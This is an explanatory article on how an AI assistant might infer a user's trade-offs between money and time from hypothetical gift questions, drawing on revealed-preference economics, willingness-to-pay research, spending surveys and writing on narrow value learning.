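# Inferring what a user values from hypothetical gifts of money, time and other resources

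## What is a gift question, and why would an AI system ask one?

A gift question is about what a person would do with a hypothetical gift, such as $100 or a free afternoon, or how much of that resource would be as good as some other outcome. An AI system can ask someone gift questions to learn how they trade one good thing against another, then use the answers when it makes decisions for them. The method draws on economics, where researchers ask people about sums of money to learn how much they value things, and on AI research into how machines might learn what people want.

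Suppose an assistant runs errands for a woman with a full-time job. She needs a document from a city office. She can queue for free, or the assistant can pay $9 for an express service that saves her 30 minutes. She asked for the document and did not mention the queue. Should the assistant pay for the express service?

The express service costs $18 for each hour it saves her. If a free hour is worth more than that to her, the assistant should pay for the service, and if it is worth less, she should queue. The assistant doesn't need to know anything else about her, such as her religion, her hopes for her children or her views on how to live. It needs a precise value for her time only if that value is close to $18, since the decision should be the same whether her hour is worth $25 or $60.

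An assistant that never asks what something is worth to a user still assumes a figure, because every decision to pay or not to pay implies one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens et al., 2026) derives the willingness to pay implied by language models' choices when they act as travel assistants, and stresses careful model selection, prompt design and representation of the user. If an assistant doesn't ask, the value it places on a user's half-hour may depend on which model it runs on, when it should depend on the user.

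### Utility, marginal utility, exchange rate, counterfactual

*Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is according to a person's own preferences. If they would rather spend the evening at the cinema than ironing, the cinema gets the higher number. The scale is arbitrary, much as it is for temperature.

*Marginal utility* is the utility added by one more small unit of a resource. An extra $20 gives a person more utility when she has $30 left before payday than it does the day after her salary arrives.

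An *exchange rate* is the most of one resource that a person would give up for one unit of another. If she would give up at most $20 for an extra free hour, her rate is $20 per hour. The exchange rate between money and time is called the *value of time*.

A *counterfactual* is what would happen if some fact were different. Here, the fact is what resources the person has. If she has $400 in her account, "With $500 she would get the brakes on her bicycle fixed" is a claim about a counterfactual.

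These terms turn the decision about the queue into a line of arithmetic. Write *h* for the utility that one more free hour would add for her and *d* for the utility that one more dollar would add. Paying $9 for half an hour makes her better off when

0.5 × *h* > 9 × *d*, which is the same as *h* / *d* > 18.

The ratio *h* / *d* is her exchange rate in dollars per hour. Someone who multiplied all her utilities by ten would change *h* and *d* and leave the ratio where it was, so the assistant never has to find out how much utility an hour "really" contains. (The arithmetic assumes that half an hour and $9 are small beside what she already has, so that the rate holds steady across the whole trade.)

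### Use questions and matching questions

A *use question* asks what the person would do with the resource: "What would you do with an extra $100?" Her answer is a plan, which shows that she prefers the use she picks to the others she had in mind. If she would pay someone to clean the flat on Saturday, she is willing to trade money for time, and the express service may be worth buying. If she would put the $100 towards the rent, the assistant has a reason not to spend her $9. The assistant can't get a number directly from a plan.

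With a *matching question*, the system asks for the number directly: "How much money would be as good to you as having this half-hour back?" If she says $12, her rate is $24 an hour, and paying $9 leaves her $3 better off by her own reckoning. If she says $6, her rate is $12 an hour and she should queue. Her answer goes directly into the inequality. The drawback is that she has to put a price on something she may never have thought of in terms of money.

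Economists ask large samples of people a question much like the matching question. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, used online choice experiments to estimate how much money American adults would need in return for going without AI chatbots for a month. The mean was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, while the median was $3.40 and then $11.40. By these estimates, half of the people in 2026 would have given up their chatbots for a month for $11.40 or less. An assistant that assumed the average for each of them, instead of asking, would have overestimated the amount by a factor of more than ten.

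The assistant can also check the answers to the two forms against each other. Suppose she would spend the imagined $100 on four hours of cleaning that she would otherwise do herself, but then says a free hour is worth $5 to her. Her plan suggests a value of about $25 an hour. Perhaps she hates cleaning much more than she hates queues, or perhaps she gave the $5 answer without much thought. Either way, the assistant has reason to ask again before relying on the $5 figure.

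### Questions and observed choices

The assistant might instead look at what she has done. Last month she took a $14 taxi when the bus, on which she has a pass, would have taken 40 minutes longer. She paid the equivalent of $21 for each hour saved, so her time was worth at least that much to her that day, unless she took the taxi because it was raining, her bag was heavy, or she was late for something very important.

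The taxi ride has one clear advantage over any gift question, which is that she paid with real money. Answers about imagined money are open to *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. But the rain and the bag also affected her decision to take the taxi, while a gift question can isolate the value of her time. Gift questions can also cover choices that have never come up. If nobody has ever offered her a paid way past a queue, her bank statements contain no evidence of what she would pay for one.

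Inference from behaviour also needs an assumption about how people behave. *Utility extraction*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much early writing on AI safety appeared, defines its subject as the semi-automatic acquisition of a decision maker's preferences about the outcomes of a decision problem. According to the entry, methods that infer preferences from behaviour assume that the behaviour is consistent, and because real behaviour is often inconsistent, they can extract only trivial utility functions. That seems too harsh for a task this small. The assistant could infer from a handful of taxi rides that her rate is probably above $18, even if she is not very consistent, and the decision about the express service doesn't require settling whether choices reveal what a person values in any deeper sense. A sensible assistant would use both kinds of evidence.

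### Ambitious and narrow value learning

*Value learning* is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want from evidence, such as their behaviour and their answers, instead of having programmers write the goal down. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow. A narrow system learns the person's current subgoals and instrumental values (things the person wants because they help get something else). His example is a system that learns that he wants an appointment on Tuesday and that he does not want to inconvenience anyone.

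Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, gives a stricter definition of the ambitious form in *What is ambitious value learning?* The system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough for the system to make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Imitation cannot do this, since at best it matches human performance. Shah notes that even small errors in specifying a system's goal can lead to bad results. An error about the express service is less dangerous, because if the rate is wrong by a few dollars an hour, the user loses $9 or half an hour.

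Shah asks whether the ambitious form is possible even in principle, given unlimited computing power and data. The data include experiments that place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and record what the person does. Such an experiment is an extreme gift question because it can change every fact about a person's life, rather than just one, as "Suppose you had another $100" does. A commenter on the post objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so no series of such experiments could yield one complete and consistent utility function. The objection has force against the fake memories but almost none against the $100, because having another $100 in the bank doesn't make a user a different person.

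There is a more direct reason to think that gift questions are not enough for the ambitious project. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines a system that has a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The table would include the human's answer to every possible gift question. He thinks that getting from this table to any reasonable approximation of what the human wants is still an open problem. To do better than the human, the system has to separate the human's mistakes from the human's aims, and a more accurate record of behaviour doesn't show which is which. He does allow that inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is more or less right. Driving from one place to another is narrow enough, unlike designing a city. Deciding whether to pay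 $9 to skip a queue is also narrow enough.

The two projects also differ in what the person has to supply. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes his preferences as a function *U* that assigns a number to every possible world, and says of it, "I certainly don't know it." Nobody could report such a function on request. He suggests that a system might evaluate actions instead of whole worlds, because possible worlds are vast and complicated while "actions are close to home." A working woman can report that an hour is worth about $24 to her this week, and that exchange rate between two things she uses every day is even closer to home than an action.

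Gift questions therefore suit the narrow form. They concern small changes to the person's present life, their answers give a trade-off that a particular task needs, and the task can tolerate some imprecision in those answers. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* says that where a person's preferences are inconsistent or incomplete, it is enough for the system to do at least as well as a human would and to make improvements that humans would reliably recognise as such. If she says in the morning that an hour is worth $20 to her and in the evening that it is worth $26, her answers are inconsistent, but the assistant should buy the express service on either one. Money and hours are also useful to ask about because they serve many aims. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors* treats gaining money as a subgoal that a broad range of values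 share.

Christiano is not sure that the narrow form is enough in the long run. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want such plans, not just corrections of simple errors. But he suggests that narrow learning may be able to do more than it seems. A system could learn robust preferences such as "remain in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and pursue them with all its ingenuity, and it could keep querying its users as conditions change. Repeated querying is the useful part for the assistant, because it can ask again in November instead of relying on a rate from March.

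The assistant should also be ready to set the rate aside. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano describes a system that treats a learned utility function as an approximation and departs from it when it predicts that its users would object to the consequences. Suppose she has boycotted the company behind the express service for years. The assistant should not pay for the service, even though it is still worth its price at her rate of $24 an hour.

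A broader objection is that some values can't be compared on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility representations neglect this possible *incommensurability* of human values, and proposes instead aligning AI systems with normative standards appropriate to their social roles. The objection matters little for half an hour in a queue, but it matters a lot if a user would have spent that half-hour with her dying father. If she refuses to name a sum for that time, the assistant would be foolish to treat her refusal as a very large number. A good human secretary would know not to ask, and a standard tied to the assistant's role would require roughly the same.

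### Related proposals

The use of gift questions by AI systems has no recognised founding text. Much of the reasoning for it comes from Christiano's posts, including the point in *Scalable AI control* that many different values share the same instrumental subgoals. But none of the posts described above proposes asking users about imagined gifts.

*One-step hypothetical preferences* describes the nearest published idea. It considers every brief hypothetical intervention that someone might make on a person within a short period, such as a week, and the ways of thinking about a matter that each would lead the person to consider. No one could test a person on all of these, so the AI has to estimate the results and, from them, the person's preferences. According to the post, the results will probably contain many contradictions. A gift question poses only one hypothetical about one resource, so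 the assistant can ask it directly.

Asking about a person's attitude can change it, though. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, considers a person's attitude to a violin and concludes that in the real world a system could ask one question, or perhaps two, before the attitude changed and tainted any later answers. A commenter wondered whether the tainted answer might instead be the original one, which the person gave before thinking about the subject for long.

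## How does an answer about a gift become an estimate of utility?

Let V(*m*) be the highest utility a person can reach with *m* dollars at today's prices. With $200 she can afford many combinations of groceries, taxis, cinema tickets and savings, and V(200) is the utility of the combination she likes best. An imagined gift of *g* dollars changes the highest utility she can reach from V(*m*) to V(*m* + *g*).

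The slope of V at *m* is her marginal utility of money, the *d* of the queue example. A small gift of *g* dollars therefore adds about *g* × *d*. The slope usually gets flatter as she gets richer, because people tend to buy what they need most first. Economists often assume a logarithmic curve, V(*m*) = ln *m*. On that curve, a gift of $100 adds

ln(1,100) − ln(1,000) = 0.095 if she has $1,000, but only

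ln(10,100) − ln(10,000) = 0.010 if she has $10,000.

The same $100 adds nearly ten times as much utility when she has $1,000. But the logarithm is only a convenient guess, and her actual utility curve may bend more or less.

V also depends on prices. If every cleaner in town doubles their fees, she may plan to spend a gift differently, even though she wants the same things as before.

### Use questions give inequalities

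Suppose she would spend an imagined $60 on a concert ticket. She could have done anything else that costs $60 or less, so the ticket must be at least as good to her as any of those alternatives:

U(concert) ≥ U(any other use of the $60).

She could always put the $60 with the rest of her money, which would add about 60 × *d* to her utility, so the ticket adds at least that much. It might add far more, since she might have been willing to pay $200 for it. Only a refusal gives an upper bound, so the assistant also has to find a price at which she would say no.

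Economists call this way of inferring preferences from purchases *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson pioneered in 1938. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state its rule in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. If a person buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she gets at least as much utility from the bundle she bought. If the other bundle would have cost strictly less, she gets strictly more utility from the one she bought, because she could have bought the other and had money left over.

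A single inequality doesn't show much, but several can contradict each other. Suppose a restaurant meal costs $30 and an hour of cleaning costs $15, and she says she would spend a $90 gift on three meals. The assistant then swaps the two prices, and she says she would spend it on three hours of cleaning. At the original prices, three hours of cleaning would have cost only $45, so she must prefer the three meals. At the swapped prices, three meals would have cost only $45, so she must prefer the three hours of cleaning. No utility function in which more is better can produce both answers.

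The condition that rules out such circles, however many purchases they run through, is the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a utility function of this kind satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising: if a set of purchases contains no such circle, some continuous, increasing utility function explains all of them. To find one, give each situation *t* a utility number *u*ₜ and a positive multiplier λₜ so that, for every pair of situations *s* and *t*,

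*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices in *t* − cost of bundle *t* at those prices).

The multiplier works as a marginal utility of money. If bundle *s* would have cost her $10 more than the bundle she chose in situation *t*, it can be better than her choice by at most 10 × λₜ, because another $10 was worth at most that much to her. A computer can search for suitable numbers with routine linear programming.

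The estimate depends on the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, any set of purchases could have come from someone who was indifferent between all the options.

Gift questions suit this theory well because the assistant can choose prices and budgets that make careless answers likely to contradict each other. Consistent answers will still fit many different utility functions. The theory also assumes that her preferences stay the same from one answer to the next. If she took up running in June, her answers from March and November may contradict each other even though she answered carefully both times.

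### Matching questions give equalities

Let V⁺(*m*) be the highest utility she can reach with *m* dollars and an extra free half-hour. If she says that $12 would be as good to her as the half-hour, the assistant can write

V(*m* + 12) = V⁺(*m*).

Economists call the $12 the *equivalent variation* of the half-hour. If the assistant asks about several outcomes, it can use the dollar amounts as utility numbers, called a *money-metric utility*. Suppose a free Friday afternoon is as good to her as $90, a concert as good as $70, and a new kettle as good as $25. These amounts rank the outcomes by her preference, and the assistant doesn't need to work out the shape of V.

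But it can't always add the sums. If the concert is on Friday afternoon and she would otherwise be at work, the ticket and the afternoon off may be worth well over $160 together. The sums also depend on what she has now. After a pay rise, she might say $130 for the same afternoon.

### A worked example: the cleaning visit

Take a user who can hire a cleaner for a visit that saves her three hours. She would pay $50 for the visit and refuse at $60, and she gives the same answers whether the money is a gift or part of her income. With *h* and *d* as in the queue example, her answers mean that

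3*h* ≥ 50*d* and 3*h* ≤ 60*d*, so 16.67 ≤ *h* / *d* ≤ 20.

An hour is worth between $16.67 and $20 to her. If she also needs a document from the city office, the assistant can't tell from this range whether to buy the express service, which costs $18 for each hour it saves. It could ask whether she would pay $54 for a visit, which works out at $18 an hour. If she would, it should buy the express service. Without asking, it would have to estimate how likely each value in the range is.

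The calculation assumes that she values the visit only for the hours it frees. Suppose she also dislikes cleaning, and would pay $5 an hour to swap it for an equally long task she doesn't mind. Then $15 of what she would pay for the three-hour visit is for avoiding the cleaning. The assistant should subtract that from both ends of the range, which leaves $35 to $45 for the three hours, or $11.67 to $15 an hour. At that rate she should now queue, provided she doesn't mind queueing.

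The error can also go the other way. If she puts on music and enjoys cleaning, and that enjoyment is worth $3 an hour to her, the visit takes away $9 worth of enjoyment. Her answers would then imply that she values an hour at between $19.67 and $23, and the assistant should pay for the express service. So the same two answers about the visit are compatible with opposite decisions about the queue.

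She might also care about how well the cleaner does the job, or about having a stranger in her home. The assistant could ask about other ways to save time, such as grocery delivery or a faster train, which have different side effects. If her answers all imply a value near $18 an hour, her feelings about cleaning probably aren't distorting the estimate much.

### If she would buy the visit only with gift money

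Suppose she would spend a $50 gift on the visit but wouldn't spend $50 of her own pay on it. She may be close to indifferent about buying it, in which case being a little richer makes each dollar matter slightly less to her, and that is enough to make her buy. Or she may treat windfalls differently from pay, for example by regarding gift money as money for treats and her pay as money for bills.

If she is close to indifferent, her answers are very informative. Suppose she has $1,000, her utility from money is logarithmic, and the visit adds a fixed amount *k* to it. She buys the visit with the gift, so *k* is at least ln(1,050) − ln(1,000). She refuses to buy it with her own money, so *k* is at most ln(1,000) − ln(950). The most she would pay from her own $1,000 is then between $47.62 and $50, so an hour is worth between $15.87 and $16.67 to her. This range is narrower than the one the assistant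 got from the two prices in the original example.

It can test this explanation by asking whether she would spend $40 of her own money on the visit. If she is close to indifferent at $50, she should readily say yes. If she says no, a $50 gift is too small to account for the difference between her answers, and she is probably treating the gift as a separate kind of money.

The test works less well for someone who is short of cash. If she has only $100 until payday, a $50 gift increases her money by half. By the same calculation, the most she would pay from her own money could be anywhere from $33.33 to $50, so it would not be surprising if she refused to pay $40.

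If she does treat windfalls differently, she has two exchange rates, and the assistant should use the one that fits the decision. The fee for the express service would come out of her ordinary money, so the assistant should use the rate from her answer about her pay.

### What she turned down

The inequality from a use question compares the chosen use with the alternatives, so the alternatives determine how much the assistant can learn. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) worked out how much a choice should reveal and compared the results with people's judgments. In their model, a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(U), where U is the sum of the utilities of the things in it, so she usually, but not always, picks what she likes best. An observer starts with probabilities for her utilities and,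 after seeing her choice, updates them by Bayes's rule to get a *posterior*.

In the worked example, each item has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so its expected utility is 1.40 before anyone chooses. The table shows the expected utility of item X after an observer sees different choices.

| She chose | She turned down | Expected utility of X |
|---|---|---|
| A and X together | B and X together | 1.40 |
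| A and X together | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, B (separately) | 1.56 |

If every option includes X, the user's choice provides no evidence about how much she values X. If an option combines X with something else, she may have chosen it for the other thing. The strongest evidence comes from her choosing X by itself over several alternatives.

In the first experiment, 85 undergraduates ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a preference for X. Half of the students saw choices between sweets and the other half saw choices between electric shocks, where a preference for X meant tolerating it better. The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues tried a cruder rule that considers only how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite, and ignores how likely she would be to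 make that choice anyway. For sweets, this rule's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at −0.51. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated every answer consistent with a love of clean floors as evidence that the user loves them.

In the second experiment, 160 people online compared choices made by two people. In one comparison, the first person took a bag with X and another sweet, and passed up two bags with two sweets each. The second person took X alone and passed up two single sweets. The first person gave up more, which suggests a stronger preference for X, but may have wanted the other sweet in the bag. Participants tended to judge that the person who took X alone had the stronger preference for it, matching the model's prediction. Darren Newtson had found the same result in a 1974 study but could not explain it.

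The third experiment, with 30 participants, tested whether people expect others to always choose what they like best. If they did, seeing someone repeat a choice would give them no new information. Participants judged repeated choices to be stronger evidence of a preference, so they seem to allow for some randomness. An assistant should do the same and treat "she would refuse at $60" as very probable but not certain, since the answer may have been careless.

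These experiments tested how people interpret each other's choices but didn't check whether the interpretations were true. The lesson for gift questions still follows from the model's arithmetic. If the assistant asks what the user would do with $600 and she says she would spend a weekend in Lisbon, she may want the sunshine, the food or a visit to an old friend. The assistant would learn more about each of these if it offered a smaller gift and a choice of a few separate uses. If it asks an open question, it should also ask what else she considered, because it can't otherwise know what she turned down.

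The model adds utilities together, which fails for things that are useful only in combination, such as a disc and a disc player. It also wrongly treats similar alternatives as independent. In a well-known example, a commuter chooses to drive rather than take a red bus. If the assistant had also listed a blue bus that was otherwise identical, the model would infer from the same choice that she liked driving more, although she had turned down nothing new. The assistant should therefore avoid listing near-duplicate uses.

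### Paying for something and giving it up

The figure a person gives can depend on whether she is buying or selling. Her *willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most she would give to get something, and her *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least she would take to part with it. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, Horowitz describes the typical experiment. Some people receive a coffee mug and state the least money they would accept to give it back, while others state the most they would pay for one. The amounts asked are usually much higher than the amounts offered.

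Even someone with perfectly consistent preferences can be expected to show some gap between what they would pay for something and what they would want to give it up. On the logarithmic curve, a woman with $1,000 who would pay at most $50 for the cleaning visit would want $52.63 to give it up. If she would pay at most $900 for something, she would want $9,000 to give it up, since her savings limit what she can pay but not what she can ask. In *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Hanemann (1991) showed that the gap can also be larger when a good has fewer substitutes. A cleaning visit is cheap and easy to replace, so in theory the two figures should be within a few dollars of each other.

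The gaps that researchers measure are often too large for this explanation. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults about lottery tickets and paid them according to some of their choices. A typical ticket had a 50% chance of paying 10,000 points, worth about $10. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90% of its expected value but pay only 68% to buy one. Of the participants, 58% asked for more than they would pay, 12% gave equal figures, and 30% asked for less.

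Chapman and colleagues found that the amount a person would pay for something and the amount they would accept to give it up were either uncorrelated or weakly negatively correlated. The assistant therefore can't ask for one figure and apply a standard discount to estimate the other. Careless answers don't seem to be the reason, since people gave similar answers when the survey measured the same thing twice. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, reports a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.2 across published experiments with university students, which is still too low to predict one figure from the other with much accuracy.

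A gift question might seem to avoid the usual gap between what people would accept to give something up and what they would pay to get it. When the assistant asks a user how much money would be as good as a free half-hour, she compares two gains and owns neither, so she isn't buying or selling. In standard theory, her answer should equal her willingness to accept, because both are the sum that would leave her as well off as having the half-hour. For something this small, that sum should be only slightly more than she would pay. If the gap comes from people's reluctance to part with what they own, a gift question of this kind should remove most of it.

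The gift framing may not remove the whole gap, however. In the lottery surveys, buyers paid out of 10,000 points that the survey had just given them, and the gap remained. So a use question that has her spend an imagined gift on something is still a question about buying. Chapman and colleagues also discuss whether people treat the option that stays the same in a list of choices as something they already own. If the assistant keeps offering the half-hour while it raises the money from $5 to $30, she may start to think of the half-hour as hers.

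Uncertainty may also cause the gap between what people ask for a thing and what they offer for it. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* attributes the gap to people not knowing how much they will like the thing. It predicts no gap for a definite sum of money, since nobody would pay more than $20 for $20 or sell it for less. If that is right, calling the thing a gift wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, but asking about familiar things, such as an hour at home, would.

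*Cautious Utility*, one theory that Chapman and colleagues think fits their results, suggests another interpretation of the cleaning example. In this theory, a person who is unsure what something is worth won't pay more than the lowest value she thinks plausible, and won't sell it for less than the highest. If she thinks the visit is worth between $50 and $60, she would pay $50 for it but want $60 to give it up. The range of $16.67 to $20 an hour might then describe her uncertainty, and further questions wouldn't necessarily narrow it.

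The safest course is to ask about the trade the assistant would actually make. If it is deciding whether to buy the express service, it should ask what she would pay to save the time. If it is considering a slower train to save her money, it should ask what she would need in return for the lost hour. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith make a similar distinction for economic surveys, and note that most researchers are still reluctant to ask the second kind of question because they doubt the answers are reliable.

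### What the answers can't provide

Gift questions can't determine the overall scale of utility. The assistant could multiply all of a user's utilities by ten, or add 500 to each of them, and every inequality and equality above would still hold. The 0.095 that a $100 gift adds at $1,000 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other gains to the same person, such as the 0.010 that the gift adds at $10,000.

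Even that comparison depends on the logarithmic curve, which the assistant can partly check by asking the most she would pay for the cleaning visit if she had $10,000, ten times as much money, and there were no cheaper cleaner. If the visit adds the same utility however much money she has, the curve implies that her answer should rise from $50 to $500. If she says $80, the marginal utility of her money falls much more slowly than the curve implies.

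The answers also cannot show how one person's utility compares with another's. Suppose one housemate has $1,000, the other has $10,000, and both have logarithmic utility. If the assistant uses the same scale for both, an extra $100 adds 0.095 to the poorer housemate's utility and about 0.01 to the richer one's. But the assistant could multiply all of the richer housemate's utilities by twenty without changing any of her answers, and the $100 would then add 0.2 for her. There may be good reasons to give the money to the poorer housemate, but they have to come from a view about fairness or well-being, not from either housemate's answers.

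Finally, money can't buy some of the things people value. If a woman wants her brother to forgive her, that will never come up in her plans for an imagined $100. The assistant can ask about it in a matching question, but there may be no sum *g* for which V(*m* + *g*) is as high as the utility of his forgiveness. The equation then has no solution, and the assistant can't estimate an exchange rate, however many questions it asks.

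## Do people spend extra money as they say they would?

The estimates so far assume that the user would do what she says. If she says she would spend an imagined $60 on a concert ticket, the assistant writes down an inequality that is wrong if she would really have saved the money. Economists have studied the same problem because governments that cut taxes or send out rebates want to know how much of the money people will spend. A person's *marginal propensity to consume* is the share of a little extra money that she spends.

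### Answers about imagined sums

Fuster, Kaplan and Zafar (2021), in *What Would You Do with $500?*, asked 2,586 American heads of household in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's online panel about hypothetical gains and losses. For a gain, people were asked to imagine receiving an unexpected one-time payment that day. They first said whether they would spend more, the same or less over the next three months than they would have without the payment. Those who would change their spending then said by how much.

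| Imagined gain | People who would spend more | Average share those people would spend | Average share across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 18% | 53% | 7% |
| $2,500 | 22% | 43% | 9% |
| $5,000 | 36% | 36% | 12% |

74% of people said they would not change their spending if they received $500, and 8% said they would spend less. Their answers had little to do with income or savings, so an assistant that can see a user's bank balance still has to ask what she would do with the money.

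Most people, then, if asked an open question about $500, would say they would save it or pay off debt. A plan to save is still useful evidence, because it implies that the user prefers saving to the other uses of the money she considered. If she considers the three-hour cleaning visit for $50 and would rather save the whole $500, an hour is worth at most $16.67 to her, and she should queue for her document. But if she never thought of hiring the cleaner, we can't infer that limit from her plan to save.

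How much people say they would spend also depends on the period they are asked about. Colarieti, Mei and Stantcheva (2024), in *The How and Why of Household Reactions to Income Shocks*, surveyed 2,923 working-age Americans between November 2022 and January 2023. People divided an imagined $1,000 between spending, debt and savings over four quarters, using an on-screen table that updated their savings as they typed. On average they would spend 16% in the first three months and 42% over the year, and use about as much again to pay off debt. So much of what people count as savings after three months is money they expect to spend within the year. If a user says "I'd save it", the assistant should find out whether she would be saving for old age or for a holiday in a few months.

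People in the New York panel said they would spend 7% of $500 and 9% of $2,500 in the first three months, while the later survey found 16% for $1,000, about twice the share. The size of the gift can't explain the gap, since $1,000 lies between the other two amounts, but the wording may. Fuster and colleagues offered "the same" as an answer before they mentioned any amounts, to avoid pushing people towards a figure above zero, whereas Colarieti and colleagues had everyone fill in a table. The surveys also took place about six years apart, and the pandemic and burst of inflation in between may have changed people's answers.

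Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. Colarieti and colleagues sorted their respondents by the reasons they gave, classing 33% as "Spenders" and 18% as "Strongly Constrained", with most of the rest either saving as a precaution or trying to keep their spending steady. A person with plenty of cash might spend a windfall on a treat, while a person with little might spend it on something she has needed for months. Both would answer "spend $300 of it", but the assistant should be much slower to spend the second person's money on an express service. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask for their reasons. *What would you do with £500 in your own words* (2024) put standard windfall questions to 3,500 British adults in May 2023, then asked them to explain in their own words what they would buy and why.

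### What people did with real money

In 2011 the US government cut the payroll tax on workers' wages from 6.2% to 4.2%. A household earning $50,000 gained about $1,000 over the year, or about $42 per paycheck if paid twice a month. For *A Boost in the Paycheck*, Graziani, van der Klaauw and Zafar (2013) asked workers early in the year what they were doing or planning to do with the extra income, and in December what they had done with it. On average, the 154 workers who answered both times had planned to spend 13.7% of the money but reported spending 35.9%.

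Plans to save were the least reliable. Of the workers who meant to save most of the money, only 35% did, while 52% spent most of it. Of those who meant to put most of it towards debt, 67% did. Of those who meant to spend most of it, 71% did, though there were only about twenty of them. This weakens the inference about the cleaner, since people often spend money they had planned to save.

It's unclear how far the result applies to gift questions. The tax cut was real and the money was already arriving, so people might predict even less accurately when the money is imaginary. But the tax cut was also easy to miss. Only 27% of the workers in the first survey knew about it before the researchers told them. An extra $42 is hard to notice in a paycheck, so by December some workers may have been guessing where it had gone. Mistakes in their December reports would make their plans look less accurate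 than they were. A single payment of $500 would be easier to track.

People's reports of what they did with a lump sum seem more reliable. In 2008 the US government sent most households a one-time stimulus payment, and Parker and Souleles compared what households said they had done with it against estimates from their recorded spending. According to Colarieti and colleagues, they found the reports highly informative, and the two methods gave similar averages. Graziani and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same payments by Parker and others, in which households that reported mostly spending the money spent 75 cents more of each dollar than households that reported mostly saving it. This comparison does use the same households for the reports and the spending. But the households were reporting on money they had already received, so it shows that people can describe their spending,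 which is easier than predicting it.

Most of the other evidence compares one group's answers with another group's behaviour. Colarieti and colleagues asked people about situations that other economists had studied with real data, including a $2,500 tax refund, a $1,500 tax bill and a mortgage payment that fell by half. The average answers were close to what people in those situations had done. For example, households in the tax refund study had waited for the money to arrive before they spent more, and the survey respondents expected to do much the same. In the comparison for job loss, the data on behaviour also came from surveys, in which people reported their actual income and spending.

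Lottery winners provide a similar comparison. Colarieti and colleagues cite an estimate by Fagereng and others, based on Norwegian administrative records, that people spend 51% of a windfall within a year. Weighted by income in the same way, the American survey answers came to 39% of an imagined $1,000 and 46% of an imagined sum equal to a tenth of the household's yearly income. These figures are fairly close for two different countries. But they come from different people, and nobody had asked the Norwegian winners beforehand what they would do, so the comparison can't show whether individuals spend what they say they would.

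A survey can predict a group's average spending accurately even if every individual answer is wrong. Suppose half of a group say they would spend all of a gift and half say they would save it, but each half then does the opposite. The group's total spending would still match the survey's prediction. A finance ministry could rely on that total, but an assistant needs to know whether its one user would spend the money or save it.

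The figures for real spending are also uncertain. Estimates based on surveys suggest that households spent about a third of the 2008 payments, while Parker and others estimated between 50% and 90% from spending data, a range that *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals* calls very high. For the first pandemic payment of 2020, Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that households had used 29% for consumption by the end of June. Colarieti and colleagues asked people to recall what they did with that payment over three months, and got an answer close to the roughly 50% that other economists had estimated from bank and card data. When estimates for the same payment differ this much, a survey can agree with "real behaviour" partly because there are several figures it could match.

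Later pandemic payments at least show that people's answers are stable. In a January 2021 survey, Liberty Street Economics found that 68% of households had received a second payment, averaging $1,314. *Stimulus Spending Shows Focus on Financial Discipline*, in 401(k) Specialist, reports that households had spent or planned to spend about a quarter of that payment, and gave the same figure for the third one in March. The New York Fed described the actual and expected uses as remarkably stable. These are also group averages, and they combine money already spent with money people still planned to spend.

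### How large is the bias?

Hypothetical bias can affect the level of people's answers or their ranking. If everyone spends 20 percentage points more than they say, the level is wrong, but the people who say they would spend the most still do. An assistant could fix this by adding 20 points to every answer. If the people who say they would spend the most actually spend no more than the rest, the ranking is wrong, and correcting the average won't fix it.

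The tax-cut study shows errors of both kinds. Workers reported spending 2.6 times as much as they had planned, which is a large error in level. Multiplying each plan by 2.6 would correct the average, but the prediction would stay at zero for workers who had planned to spend nothing, even those who then spent some of the money. About 65% of the sample had planned to spend nothing, but by December only about 42% reported having spent nothing.

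Graziani and colleagues measured the error in ranking by correlating the share of the money that workers planned for each use with the share they later reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the plans predicted the reports perfectly, apart from any error in level, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.25 for spending, 0.36 for saving and 0.51 for debt. Its square is the share of the variation between workers that their plans could account for, which is about 6% for spending and 26% for debt. Plans for debt may have been more accurate because someone with a credit-card bill knows what she owes and has probably already decided to pay it, while a plan to do "some spending" can be vague.

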